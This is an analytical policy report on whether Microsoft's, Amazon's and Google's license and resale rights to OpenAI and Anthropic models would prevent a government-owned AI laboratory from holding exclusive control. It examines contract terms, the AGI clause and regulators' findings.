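# Cloud companies' rights to OpenAI and Anthropic models and the prospect of a government-run AI laboratory

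## What a government-owned AI laboratory would need to control, and why cloud contracts might stand in the way

OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude, rent much of their computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the cost of training the largest models drove every leading developer into such partnerships. Each of the three suppliers is also a cloud partner, meaning a company that both sells computing power to an AI developer and holds shares in it, a license to its models or the right to resell them. If the US government hired OpenAI or Anthropic to run a public laboratory, a cloud partner might have a claim on what the laboratory made.

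No such laboratory exists, but the idea of public control dates back some years. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. A reply in Lawfare proposed the Apollo program as a better template. Early in 2026 the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, clashed with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. The dispute prompted *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* in The Cairo Review. By October *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) had called for outright public ownership.

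### A public site with a private operator

The United States has long owned laboratories that others run. During the Manhattan Project, the University of California began operating what is now Los Alamos National Laboratory. The university supplied the scientists and managers, while the government owned the land, buildings and machines. Such a site is called a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory.

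Under an operating contract, the government decides what it needs and pays for it, while the contractor runs the facility and works with officials on technical solutions, according to the National Academies' *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013). This relationship is much closer than an ordinary purchase. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* lists special requirements for work direction, security, cost controls and site management. The relationship can also last decades. Iowa State University, for example, won the contract for Ames Laboratory in 2007 for five years, with options for fifteen more.

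Even at a weapons laboratory, public ownership of the site does not give the government ownership of everything people create there. Sandia National Laboratories is a nuclear weapons laboratory of the Department of Energy, but its staff work for a subsidiary of Honeywell, the industrial manufacturer. Honeywell wholly owns this firm, which is known only for managing Sandia. According to the acknowledgement in *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper by a Sandia employee, the employee owns the paper and the government has a non-exclusive license to publish and reproduce it for government purposes.

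Many of these laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers, which is a separate label. "Government-owned, contractor-operated" describes who owns the property and who runs it, and it also applies to the Army's ammunition plants, which are not research centers. "Federally funded research and development center" is a status under federal procurement rules. An agency sponsors such a center to meet a long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well, and the center may not compete for other work. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2020) treats these centers as a special type of government-owned, contractor-operated center. A single paragraph of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's contract describes the laboratory as both. Under that contract, the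 U.S. Department of Energy assigns the missions and the contractor carries them out.

A government-owned AI laboratory would probably combine government oversight with private developers' technical skill. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which drew on more than 100 interviews, concluded that the Department of Energy would be the most likely owner of a national project. Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists interviewed, some of them inside government, doubted that officials could run it well from day to day. The study would therefore have the government supervise the project at a high level and monitor its security closely, and it expects frontier developers to supply the technical skill. One option it presents is for a consortium of federally funded research and development centers to oversee the project.

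### The parts of a model

A frontier model depends on several things that different parties can hold. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and the architecture is the design of the network that uses them. Engineers need one body of code to train the model and another to run it. They also need the data and the methods, which cover what data to use in what order, which settings to choose, and how to turn a raw model into a useful one. Some of the knowledge required is known only to the staff and has never been written down.

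Anyone who has a model's weights, its architecture and the code to run it can use the model today, but building its successor takes more. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, who writes as a former technical employee of a frontier developer, adds further requirements, among them pipelines for making synthetic data, tools for testing models, and refined rules for predicting how performance grows with scale. In the essay's scenario, a model that the government obtains under pressure falls behind the frontier within a quarter. The timing is one insider's estimate, but it is hard to dispute that such a model would fall behind. A government that wanted to keep building frontier models would therefore want rights to methods and data as well as weights.

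Contracts can divide a model along the same lines. Microsoft's October 2025 terms with OpenAI treated "research IP", the confidential methods used to develop models, as a separate category. According to a summary by Lockwood, that category excluded architecture, weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning models. A cloud partner's right to the weights could therefore outlast its right to the methods, so a laboratory could be free of claims on one part of its work but not another.

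Know-how is difficult to control. jhallard argues that no government can seize it, and researchers in California can change employers at will because the state does not enforce non-compete agreements. Some researchers may also refuse the work. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) cites the Google employees who demanded that their company drop Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage. Hiring the developer to operate the laboratory would solve part of the problem because its staff would come with it. However, those staff may later use what they learn there to improve their employer's commercial models.

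### Exclusive in law and exclusive in practice

A government has exclusive public control of a model when only it can use, copy, pass on or withhold the model, in law and in practice. This requires that nobody else has an enforceable right to do any of those things (legal exclusivity) or has both the weights and the ability to run them (practical exclusivity).

A government could have the legal right to use a model or the practical ability to use it without having both. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model's weights can use them without any legal right to them. Lab insiders told Harris and Harris that state-backed thieves were regularly taking model weights, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, that companies may be unable to prevent such theft without government help. Conversely, a company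 can have rights it is unable to exploit. In 2025, Windows Central's *Microsoft reportedly lacks the know-how to fully leverage OpenAI's tech* described Microsoft in roughly that position.

Cloud contracts mainly affect legal exclusivity. They can also affect practical exclusivity, because a company that hosts a model has the files on its machines and may see how customers use it. In 2026, the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model after Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted officials to a way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review concluded that cloud companies might become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI. Moving the work into a government data center would end a cloud company's visibility into the model but leave its license unchanged.

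### Five things that pass for "rights to the models"

Public discussion of these partnerships tends to run together five arrangements that have quite different consequences for a public laboratory.

Ownership is the fullest form of control over a model. The owner may use the model, sell it, license it and keep others out, subject to any promises it has already made. A license is the owner's permission to do some of those things. Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products through 2032" (Microsoft, 2026), which implies that OpenAI is the owner.

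A resale right lets a company offer a model to its own customers, usually as a service. The reseller doesn't need the right to alter the model or train a new one from it. In February 2026, Amazon became the exclusive outside cloud distributor of OpenAI Frontier, a platform for managing teams of AI agents, as Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports. At the same time, Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI said it planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own AI chips. Neither company announced a license giving Amazon rights to the underlying technology.

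Shares give their holder, even a government, a portion of the company's value and often a vote, but no right to a copy of its product. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, privately pitched a government ownership stake to administration officials, and Tech Policy Press puts the figure under discussion at 5 percent. A stake of that size would give the public a share of the profits but would not change Microsoft's license.

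A developer that promises to buy computing power takes on an obligation to the cloud company. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. This commitment might leave OpenAI fragile or distracted, but it gives Microsoft no claim to a model.

Only ownership and licenses necessarily carry rights to the technology itself. An investor that put in billions may also have received a license, but the size of its investment is not evidence that it did.

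### Shutting the government out, or only sharing with it

An exclusive license is the more serious obstacle, because the developer has promised the cloud partner not to give anyone else the same permission within the agreed field. If a government laboratory needed rights in that field, the developer could not grant them without breaking that promise. The cloud partner could then ask a court to block the grant or award damages, and the government might get no secure rights.

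If the cloud partner's license is non-exclusive, the developer can still license the model to others, including the government. Federal staff could then run, copy and adapt the model as far as their own agreement allowed, but they could not stop the cloud partner from doing the same under its license. The government is in the same position with the Sandia paper. It can reproduce the text for its own purposes, but its license does not let it stop the author from offering the paper elsewhere.

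How much the cloud companies' rights to a model matter depends on what the government wants the model for. If an agency needs a tool for finding software flaws in its own networks, it loses little when Microsoft has the tool too. But an agency can't keep a dangerous model out of circulation if even one outside company may lawfully use it and pass it on.

On the published terms, Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models is a smaller obstacle than it was, because it became non-exclusive in April 2026. Before that, Microsoft hinted that it might dispute Amazon's deal with OpenAI, though it never went to court, according to Directions on Microsoft. A separate restriction tied OpenAI's application programming interface (API) products, which let customers' software send requests to a model, to Microsoft's Azure cloud. The October 2025 terms added an exception under which OpenAI "can now" give US national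 security customers API access on any cloud, which implies that the restriction had previously limited them. This is the clearest published instance of a cloud contract shaping how federal agencies could get a model, and the two companies removed the limit by agreement, without any known use of compulsion.

### The argument in four premises

The case that these contracts would prevent exclusive public control rests on four claims:

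1. The cloud partner has enforceable rights in the operator's models.
2. Those rights extend to models made later in the government's facility.
3. The government's own title does not defeat them.
4. The government cannot remove them at an acceptable cost.

The argument depends on all four premises. Someone who gave each one a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion only about a 24 percent chance.

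OpenAI and Microsoft both published the same April 2026 terms, so the existence of Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models is public. Much less is public about what Amazon and Google may do with Anthropic's models. Whether any license would cover models built in a government facility depends on the contract's wording, most of which is secret. Microsoft's announcement does not mention who pays for a model or who owns the building where it is developed. If a separate subsidiary of the developer ran the laboratory, as at Sandia, coverage might depend on whether the license binds the developer's affiliates.

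Government title to a new model would also be complicated because the operator would bring in background technology (weights, code and methods it owned before the government contract). Federal rules on data and patents may give the government strong rights in funded work first made under that contract. But a new model that starts from old weights contains both background technology and funded work, and a cloud partner with rights in the old weights could assert them against the new model.

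The premise about cost is the most open to disagreement, because what counts as "acceptable" depends on how badly the government wants the model. jhallard assumes that a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite the law, and thinks the real damage would come from researchers leaving and investors taking fright. The Cairo Review says a direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law that "would be difficult to resolve quickly". Both could be right, because the government might get the power it needs but only after, say, three years of litigation, which would be too late to be much use to a laboratory whose models become outdated in months.

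### Who has raised the question

Almost nobody has written about whether cloud contracts might stand in the way of a government-owned laboratory. The Cairo Review comes closest. It lists the possibility that "contractual arrangements with cloud providers block access" among the events that might push Washington toward compulsion, and it describes the leading developers as "embedded in cloud contracts". It does not examine any contract or address whether a license would cover a model made in a public laboratory. jhallard discusses cloud commitments only as debts, citing purchase obligations in the billions and tens of billions of dollars.

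Proposals for a national project mostly do not address cloud companies' contractual rights. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the *IV. The Project* chapter of Situational Awareness that the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge under government leadership (the quotation marks are his). Harris and Harris consider existing investors in their chapter on funding, and suggest paying them from the sale of models that are safe to sell. Payment is the right remedy for a cloud partner as a shareholder, but may not satisfy it as a licensee. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) identifies a need for research on the legal pathways for bringing existing developers into a national project. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argues for publicly owned and operated layers of AI technology, including cloud infrastructure. These would reduce the future need for a cloud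 partner, but would not cancel any rights existing partners have.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and would own all the resulting models and intellectual property. It could transfer those rights to a private company only if two-thirds of the member governments voted to allow it. The draft has no clause covering a contractor that had promised a cloud partner a license to its future models before the governments met.

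## Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and research

OpenAI began licensing its technology to Microsoft in 2019, including technology it had not yet built, and the two companies have revised the agreement several times since. The original terms gave Microsoft no rights to AGI if OpenAI built it. By 2026 the companies had removed most of that exclusion, and Microsoft held a license with an end date instead.

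### The 2019 deal and the AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested, in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would "license some of our pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. The limit to "pre-AGI" technology became known as the AGI clause. Willison (2026) traces its wording from that announcement onward in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Giving a commercial partner rights to AGI itself would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity.

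The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it much of its early money, had accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose and Microsoft of helping them. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This definition comes almost unchanged from OpenAI's 2018 charter.

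The definition of AGI may work in a mission statement, but it can be a poor fit for a contract because it leaves open which work counts, how to measure "most", and whether the system must do the work or only be able to. Until October 2025, OpenAI's board had sole authority to declare that AGI had arrived, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, so the vagueness probably favored OpenAI. The board could in principle have ended Microsoft's claim on later models by a vote. Microsoft could have gone to court, but it would have been arguing over a phrase that experts disagree about.

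Microsoft's rights before AGI were broad. In October 2020, Altman texted Musk, "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products", and added that OpenAI could still release its work itself. GPT-3 was then OpenAI's most capable language model. The message, which appears in TechYes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), is unusually direct evidence that Microsoft has held a copy of a model under its license, rather than only sending requests to one that OpenAI runs.

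Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified about the later deals in May 2026. Microsoft invested a total of $13 billion in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and each investment came with a technology agreement. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports his testimony that Microsoft received OpenAI's "know-how" and an "exclusive" license to use and sell the technology. The license excluded other companies but not OpenAI, which kept the right to sell its own work. Microsoft also gained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI and to take part in "major decisions" that affected how OpenAI commercialized the technology.

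Microsoft's need for engineers in OpenAI's offices suggests that it wanted more than a chatbot to resell. Nadella said Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had chosen to depend on OpenAI. "We were outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development," he testified, according to GeekWire. Microsoft therefore wanted to have access to whatever the partnership produced and to keep building its own knowledge.

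In 2023, after OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman, Nadella told a magazine, "We have all the IP rights and all the capability." He later said in court that he had meant to reassure customers that Microsoft's products would keep working, The American Bazaar reports, so the remark is weak evidence of what the contract contains. His testimony about the agreements was more measured. According to Redmond Channel Partner (2026), he said they gave Microsoft broad access to OpenAI's technology but not operational control of the company. For a government that wants exclusive use of a model, Microsoft's access matters more than its lack of control.

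### A definition of AGI based on profit

In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have to both outperform people at most commercially valuable work and be able to earn that sum.

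The profit test made the clause much harder for OpenAI to use, because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit before 2029. The reported wording refers to the ability to generate $100 billion in profits, so OpenAI would not have had to earn that much first, but someone would have had to forecast the profits convincingly. The clause was written to keep AGI out of commercial hands, but it now protected Microsoft until the company could expect its full return.

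A source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. That is hard to reconcile with Nadella's testimony that Microsoft had no interest in post-AGI technology under the initial agreements and gained one only in the 2025 restructuring. The source may have been describing the practical effect of a profit test that OpenAI was unlikely to meet before 2030, or the 2023 agreement may have differed from the "initial" ones Nadella meant. Sworn testimony deserves more weight than an anonymous source, although Nadella's comes through a reporter's paraphrase.

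### The October 2025 terms

OpenAI needed Microsoft's support in 2025 to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose that can still issue ordinary shares. The price included a new agreement, which the companies announced on October 28. OpenAI (2025) lists its main terms:

- Microsoft's rights to models and products run through 2032, and they now include models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
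- Its rights to research IP, the "confidential methods" of development, last until an expert panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first.
- Its rights "now exclude OpenAI's consumer hardware".
- OpenAI can give US national security customers API access on any company's cloud.

The first item removed the core of the AGI clause, so AGI would no longer end Microsoft's license to the models. It would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive position, OpenAI's revenue-share payments and, if it came before the end of 2030, the rights to research methods. Because so much money still depended on the declaration of AGI, the companies no longer left it to OpenAI's board alone and required an independent panel of experts to verify it. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that they did not announce who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would apply.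 In a joint podcast at the time, Altman and Nadella did not appear to share a definition of AGI.

Nobody outside the companies knows what "appropriate safety guardrails" requires. The phrase might only oblige Microsoft to test a post-AGI model and restrict its customers' use of it, in which case Microsoft could hold its own copy of the most dangerous model OpenAI ever makes. It might instead let OpenAI keep the weights and offer Microsoft supervised access, which would be a much weaker right.

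Microsoft's exclusivity and its license had different end dates. According to the joint post, Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted until AGI. On its earnings call the next day, Microsoft put the limit at "AGI or through 2030", while the rights to models and products ran through 2032. Even without a declaration of AGI, the license would therefore have been non-exclusive in 2031 and 2032. Microsoft's account to investors is a better authority than Lockwood's summary, which gives 2032 as the outer limit for exclusivity too.

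The exceptions for hardware and national security were both narrow. The word "now" implies that Microsoft's license had previously covered OpenAI's hardware, so the license seems to have been drafted broadly, with exclusions added by name. The hardware exception covers the devices but not the models that run on them. The national security exception does not mention copies of the weights, and it does not reduce Microsoft's own rights in the same model.

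Another term implies that Microsoft may use OpenAI's technology to develop new models of its own, as well as resell OpenAI's. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before anyone declared AGI, its models would be "subject to compute thresholds", meaning limits tied to the amount of computing used in training. The companies gave no figure, but put the thresholds well above the systems used to train the leading models of October 2025.

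In exchange for these gains, Microsoft gave up some of its control over OpenAI's other business. It lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, although OpenAI committed to large further purchases from Azure. OpenAI could now develop some products with third parties. It could also release models with open weights, which anyone may download, if the models met certain "capability criteria". This suggests that OpenAI had not previously been free to publish its models' weights as it wished.

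### The status of a model that OpenAI never sells

Developers train many models that they do not sell, for instance to test a method or help their own researchers. A model built for a government would probably not be on general sale either. How the October 2025 terms treated such a model depends on two awkwardly worded sentences.

The first sentence gives "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example of research IP. The next begins "Beyond that" and lists what falls outside the category: a model's weights and architecture, the code that runs a finished model (inference code), the code that adapts a model to a particular use (fine-tuning code), and intellectual property connected with data centers. Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights". A model consists mostly of its architecture and weights, so an internal model seems to fall inside research IP while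 its main components fall outside. Lockwood also found the division unclear.

On one reading, "beyond that" means "apart from those internal models". An entire unsold model, including its weights, would then be research IP, and the list of exclusions would apply only to models that OpenAI offers to customers. Microsoft's right to the unsold model would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. This reading fits the grammar best. It also explains why the first sentence names internal models, since there would be little point in naming them if the exclusions then removed nearly everything they contain.

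Microsoft could answer that the exclusions apply to every model. Weights would then never count as research IP, and the reference to internal models would cover only confidential knowledge about them, such as how OpenAI trained them and the results of its experiments. Microsoft would lose its rights to that knowledge at the earlier date but keep its rights to the weights, presumably through 2032. The 2032 date is inferred from the date for models and products, because the companies gave no separate date for the "non-Research IP rights".

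The word "intended" could also mean that a model's category changes with OpenAI's plans. A model would start as research IP and move into the longer-lasting category once OpenAI decided to release it. OpenAI would then have a reason to hold back a strong model as the research rights neared their end. The two companies might also disagree about what counts as internal use, for example when a model never reaches customers but writes the training data for one that does.

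Suppose OpenAI trained a model in 2029 and used it only in its own laboratory, and no panel had verified AGI. On the first reading, Microsoft's rights to the model would last through 2030. On the second, the exclusions would apply to every model, so Microsoft could keep the weights for two more years but not the research methods. On the third, the model's category would follow OpenAI's plans, so the length of Microsoft's rights would depend on whether OpenAI had decided to release the model by the end of 2030. All three readings give Microsoft some rights to the model at the start, so under the October terms OpenAI could not keep a model out of Microsoft's license simply by never selling it.

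The list of exclusions also omits the code for the original large training run and the training data, both of which a developer needs to build a successor model. If these count as confidential methods, they fall under the shorter research period. Microsoft could then run and adapt OpenAI's last models in 2031 and 2032 but would have no continuing right to the methods for making new ones. In practice Microsoft would keep some of this knowledge, because engineers who had spent years studying the methods would not forget them when the right expired.

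### Amazon's investment and the April 2026 amendment

Amazon put the exclusive license under strain on February 27, 2026, when it announced its investment in OpenAI and its role as a distributor of OpenAI Frontier. The same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the news did not change their October terms. They said Microsoft still had an "exclusive license and access to intellectual property across OpenAI models and products". They also said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged, but again did not publish the definition.

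The statement used a technical distinction to keep Amazon's deal within the contract. Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, which handle each request separately and keep no record of earlier ones. If a product that OpenAI built with Amazon made a stateless call to an OpenAI model, the call would run on Azure. The companies also wrote that Frontier would stay on Azure, and that the arrangement giving Microsoft a share of OpenAI's revenue had always included income from OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds.

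This position lasted two months. On April 27 the companies announced an amended agreement that gave up the exclusivity they had just reaffirmed.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| License to models and products | Through 2032, at first exclusive | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Research IP | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | No mention |
| Models made after AGI | Included, "with appropriate safety guardrails" | No mention |
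| Where OpenAI may sell | API products on Azure, except for national security customers | All products on any cloud, with Azure first in most cases |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Compute thresholds for Microsoft | Apply until AGI | No mention |

OpenAI became free to license and sell its models elsewhere. Because it could now use any cloud, it also largely stopped needing the exception for national security customers. In return, OpenAI agreed that reaching AGI would no longer end its payments to Microsoft, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of Microsoft's revenue. Fortune (2026) puts OpenAI's payments at 20 percent of its revenue, and GeekWire cites a report in The Information that they are capped at $38 billion.

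In *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, Foley (2026) sees the amendment as partly formalizing what was already happening, since OpenAI had struck deals with Amazon and Google. One analyst quoted there thought it would also ease regulators' worries that Microsoft was locking in customers. Microsoft's exclusive rights would have ended by the end of 2030 anyway, so it had less to lose than the word "exclusive" suggests.

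Foley and Willison both conclude that the AGI clause is gone, based on the announcement's statement that OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". That phrase means the payments no longer depend on AGI. The exclusive license has ended, so it needs no AGI trigger, and the license to models had already stopped depending on AGI in October 2025. But the phrase does not establish what happens to research IP, whose end date also depended on the panel. In April, Microsoft and OpenAI announced nothing about research methods, the panel, the guardrails or the compute thresholds.

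An amendment normally leaves in force whatever it does not change. If that holds here, Microsoft still has its research rights until the panel verifies AGI or 2030 ends. But the companies may have abolished the panel and kept only the fixed date, or Microsoft may have surrendered its research rights as part of the exchange. The announcement mentions only a license for "models and products", which gives some support to the last possibility. However, such a short summary could easily have omitted a surviving term, and Microsoft, having just given up exclusivity, would have had little reason to give up research access too without visibly getting something in return.

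Nadella's testimony two weeks later is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft will be entitled to embed one employee for every ten at OpenAI. If that right survived the amendment, Microsoft probably still expects to learn OpenAI's methods, since engineers working throughout OpenAI would see much more than finished models. However, the reporter may have been paraphrasing an older contract.

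### What ends in 2032

"Through 2032" could mean that the license expires at the end of that year, so Microsoft would have to stop using every OpenAI model, including those it already had. It could also mean that the license covers only models made by then, so Microsoft could keep using the models it had but would receive no later ones.

The published wording suggests that the license will expire. In April the companies wrote that Microsoft would "continue to have a license" through 2032, and a license that runs through a date ordinarily ends on that date. Nadella was less precise on an earnings call two days later. He described a frontier model that was "royalty-free, with all the IP rights" to which Microsoft would have access "all the way to '32", as quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings*. This could mean that after 2032 Microsoft would stop receiving new models, or that it would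 also have to stop using the ones it already has.

The Information's source had described an earlier version of the deal in a way that fits the second meaning, with Microsoft entitled to technology that OpenAI *developed* by 2030. The date would then apply to when OpenAI makes a model and would not restrict Microsoft's later use of it. But the companies have since replaced that agreement, and the source may not have chosen the word as carefully as a lawyer would.

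Microsoft would find it awkward to stop all use of OpenAI's technology suddenly, because it builds on that technology in its products. Nadella told investors on the same April call that Microsoft was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products and lower their cost, according to Microsoft (2026). Some of that work may produce models or software that combine OpenAI's technology with years of Microsoft's own development. Contracts often deal with this through a survival clause, which lists the rights that continue after the main term, or through a wind-down period. Neither company has disclosed whether this contract has such a clause, or what would happen to a model that Microsoft had adapted from OpenAI's weights.

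If the license expires, Microsoft could lawfully use a model that OpenAI finished in late 2031 for little more than a year. If the date only limits which models Microsoft receives, it could use that model indefinitely. The difference matters little for ordinary business, since a model from 2032 will probably be obsolete by 2034. It matters more for a model that a government wants nobody else to have, because a model that has fallen behind its rivals can still help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

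### Where the full wording might appear

The trial made the 2019 contract public, but the companies' own announcements about the 2025 and 2026 agreements fit on about two pages. Microsoft (2025) attached the blog post as an exhibit to its securities filing of October 29, 2025, under a rule that requires companies to share important information with all investors at once. A company can face legal consequences for misleading its investors, so the summary is probably accurate as far as it goes, but it doesn't clarify the sentences about research IP.

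OpenAI's move toward a stock market listing might make more of its contract with Microsoft public. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission but had not made a final decision on when to list its shares (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Companies that sell shares to the public must generally describe the contracts their business depends on and file them as exhibits, though they may black out some commercially sensitive terms. The definition of research IP and the rights that survive 2032 would be among the most useful passages for a government, but OpenAI and Microsoft could well ask to keep them secret.

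## Amazon's and Google's rights in Anthropic and its models

Amazon and Google each own more than an eighth of Anthropic and sell its models to their cloud customers. No published document clearly shows that either has a license to Claude's weights or to Anthropic's research methods, like the one Microsoft obtained from OpenAI. However, most of the evidence about what they are allowed to do with the models dates from 2024, and both have since signed much larger deals with Anthropic.

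### Selling Claude and using it in their own products

Businesses can buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, cloud services that offer models from several developers. Amazon says more than 100,000 organizations run Claude on Bedrock. The cloud companies bill these customers and pass the payments to Anthropic after deducting their fees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Cloud marketplaces, including Microsoft's, brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

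The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024 to decide whether they counted as mergers. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) gives the clearest public account of Amazon's rights and describes two separate permissions. Amazon can offer Claude to its cloud customers through its Bedrock service, and Anthropic has made a "long-term commitment" to put future generations of its models there too. Amazon also has a non-exclusive license to Anthropic's models "for use in Amazon services". Amazon said its engineers would use the models through Bedrock to improve existing products and build new ones.

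Anthropic's license to Amazon for Amazon's own services looks much narrower than OpenAI's license to Microsoft. An engineer who sends requests to Claude through Bedrock needs no copy of the weights and learns little about how Anthropic trained them. Amazon's machines must hold the weights to run the model, but the readable parts of the CMA's decision mention no right to copy the model for other purposes, adapt it or build a successor from it. They also give no end date for the license.

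Google's published rights are even more limited. A "Strategic Alliance Agreement" signed in March 2024 lets it distribute Anthropic's models on Vertex AI on a non-exclusive basis, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). The CMA did not list a license for Google's own products, perhaps because Google had its own Gemini models and did not ask for one. By 2026 Google, Amazon and Microsoft were all buying Anthropic's models for their own use or products, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), but buying a service gives them weaker rights than a license to the technology behind it would.

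When Amazon and Anthropic began their partnership in 2023, Amazon announced that its cloud customers would get early access to features for customizing Claude. A bank, for example, could use them to tune a version of Claude on its own documents. The announcement isn't evidence that Amazon has the right to retrain Claude for its own use.

### The FTC's look inside the contracts

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, ordered five companies to supply information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. It acted under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel written answers about a company's business. The companies sent documents through September 2024, and the FTC's technology staff published what they learned in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*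 (2025).

The staff's findings carry weight because they draw on contracts and internal papers that remain secret. But the findings are hard to apply to any one company, because the staff had to protect trade secrets. The staff blacked out names and figures, usually wrote of "one" or "at least one" partnership, and warned that a given term might not apply to all three. They also said the study was not a formal legal analysis of the partnerships.

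An anonymous finding about "at least one" of the three partnerships may not apply to Anthropic, even though two of them involve it. The finding could describe only Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, which was by far the broadest of the three on the public evidence. A finding about "multiple" partnerships must include Amazon's or Google's partnership with Anthropic, because only one of the three is Microsoft's, but readers can't tell which.

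| FTC finding | Number of partnerships | Must it include Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company has access to some core technology, in certain cases with rights to test or commercialize it | "Multiple" | Yes |
| Developer faces conditions on sharing benefits with other cloud companies | "Multiple" | Yes |
| Models on the partner's cloud must match those the developer sells directly | "At least one" | No |
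| Cloud company's leaders may consult with or advise the developer | "At least one" | No, but the CMA found this right in both |
| The partners exchange employees | "At least one" | No |
| Cloud company has the model's outputs and plans to train its own models on them | "At least one" | No |

The staff call the requirement to match models "parity". In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not release a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud, or offer its direct customers substantially better models. One cloud company wrote internally that it had sought parity in release dates, features, prices, marketing and the pay of sales staff, and marked simultaneous release as its "core ask". It may not have got everything it sought. Such a parity right depends on a release, so it would give a cloud partner no obvious claim to a model that Anthropic never put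 on sale.

The British findings on consultation rights give names that the FTC withheld. According to the CMA, both Amazon and Google may consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on "significant business issues". Google's right is set out in a side letter first signed in October 2022 and last revised in August 2024. Other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar rights.

### Access to Anthropic's technology

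The study's intellectual property section contains the best evidence that a cloud company might have more than a right to resell Claude. The FTC staff say that developers generally own their models, training methods and source code, but call it "notable" that multiple partnerships gave cloud companies access to "some of these core technologies". By the reasoning above, Amazon or Google must have had some such access by September 2024.

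This finding is less informative than it seems because the staff's list of core technologies includes finished models. Amazon had access to Claude and commercialized it by selling it through Bedrock, and Google did the same through Vertex AI. The finding would therefore be true even if neither company had seen any of Anthropic's training code.

The staff also write that the documents showed the partnerships would give cloud companies "direct access" to model specifications, development methodologies, and processes for testing and deploying models. Development methodologies are close to what Microsoft and OpenAI call research IP. The staff do not limit this statement to "at least one" partnership, so as written it covers all three. But their general warning applies here too, and "would give" may reflect what companies expected from a deal. Early in one partnership, for example, a cloud company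 listed "pretraining algorithmic insights", meaning knowledge about how to run the main stage of training, among potential collaborations.

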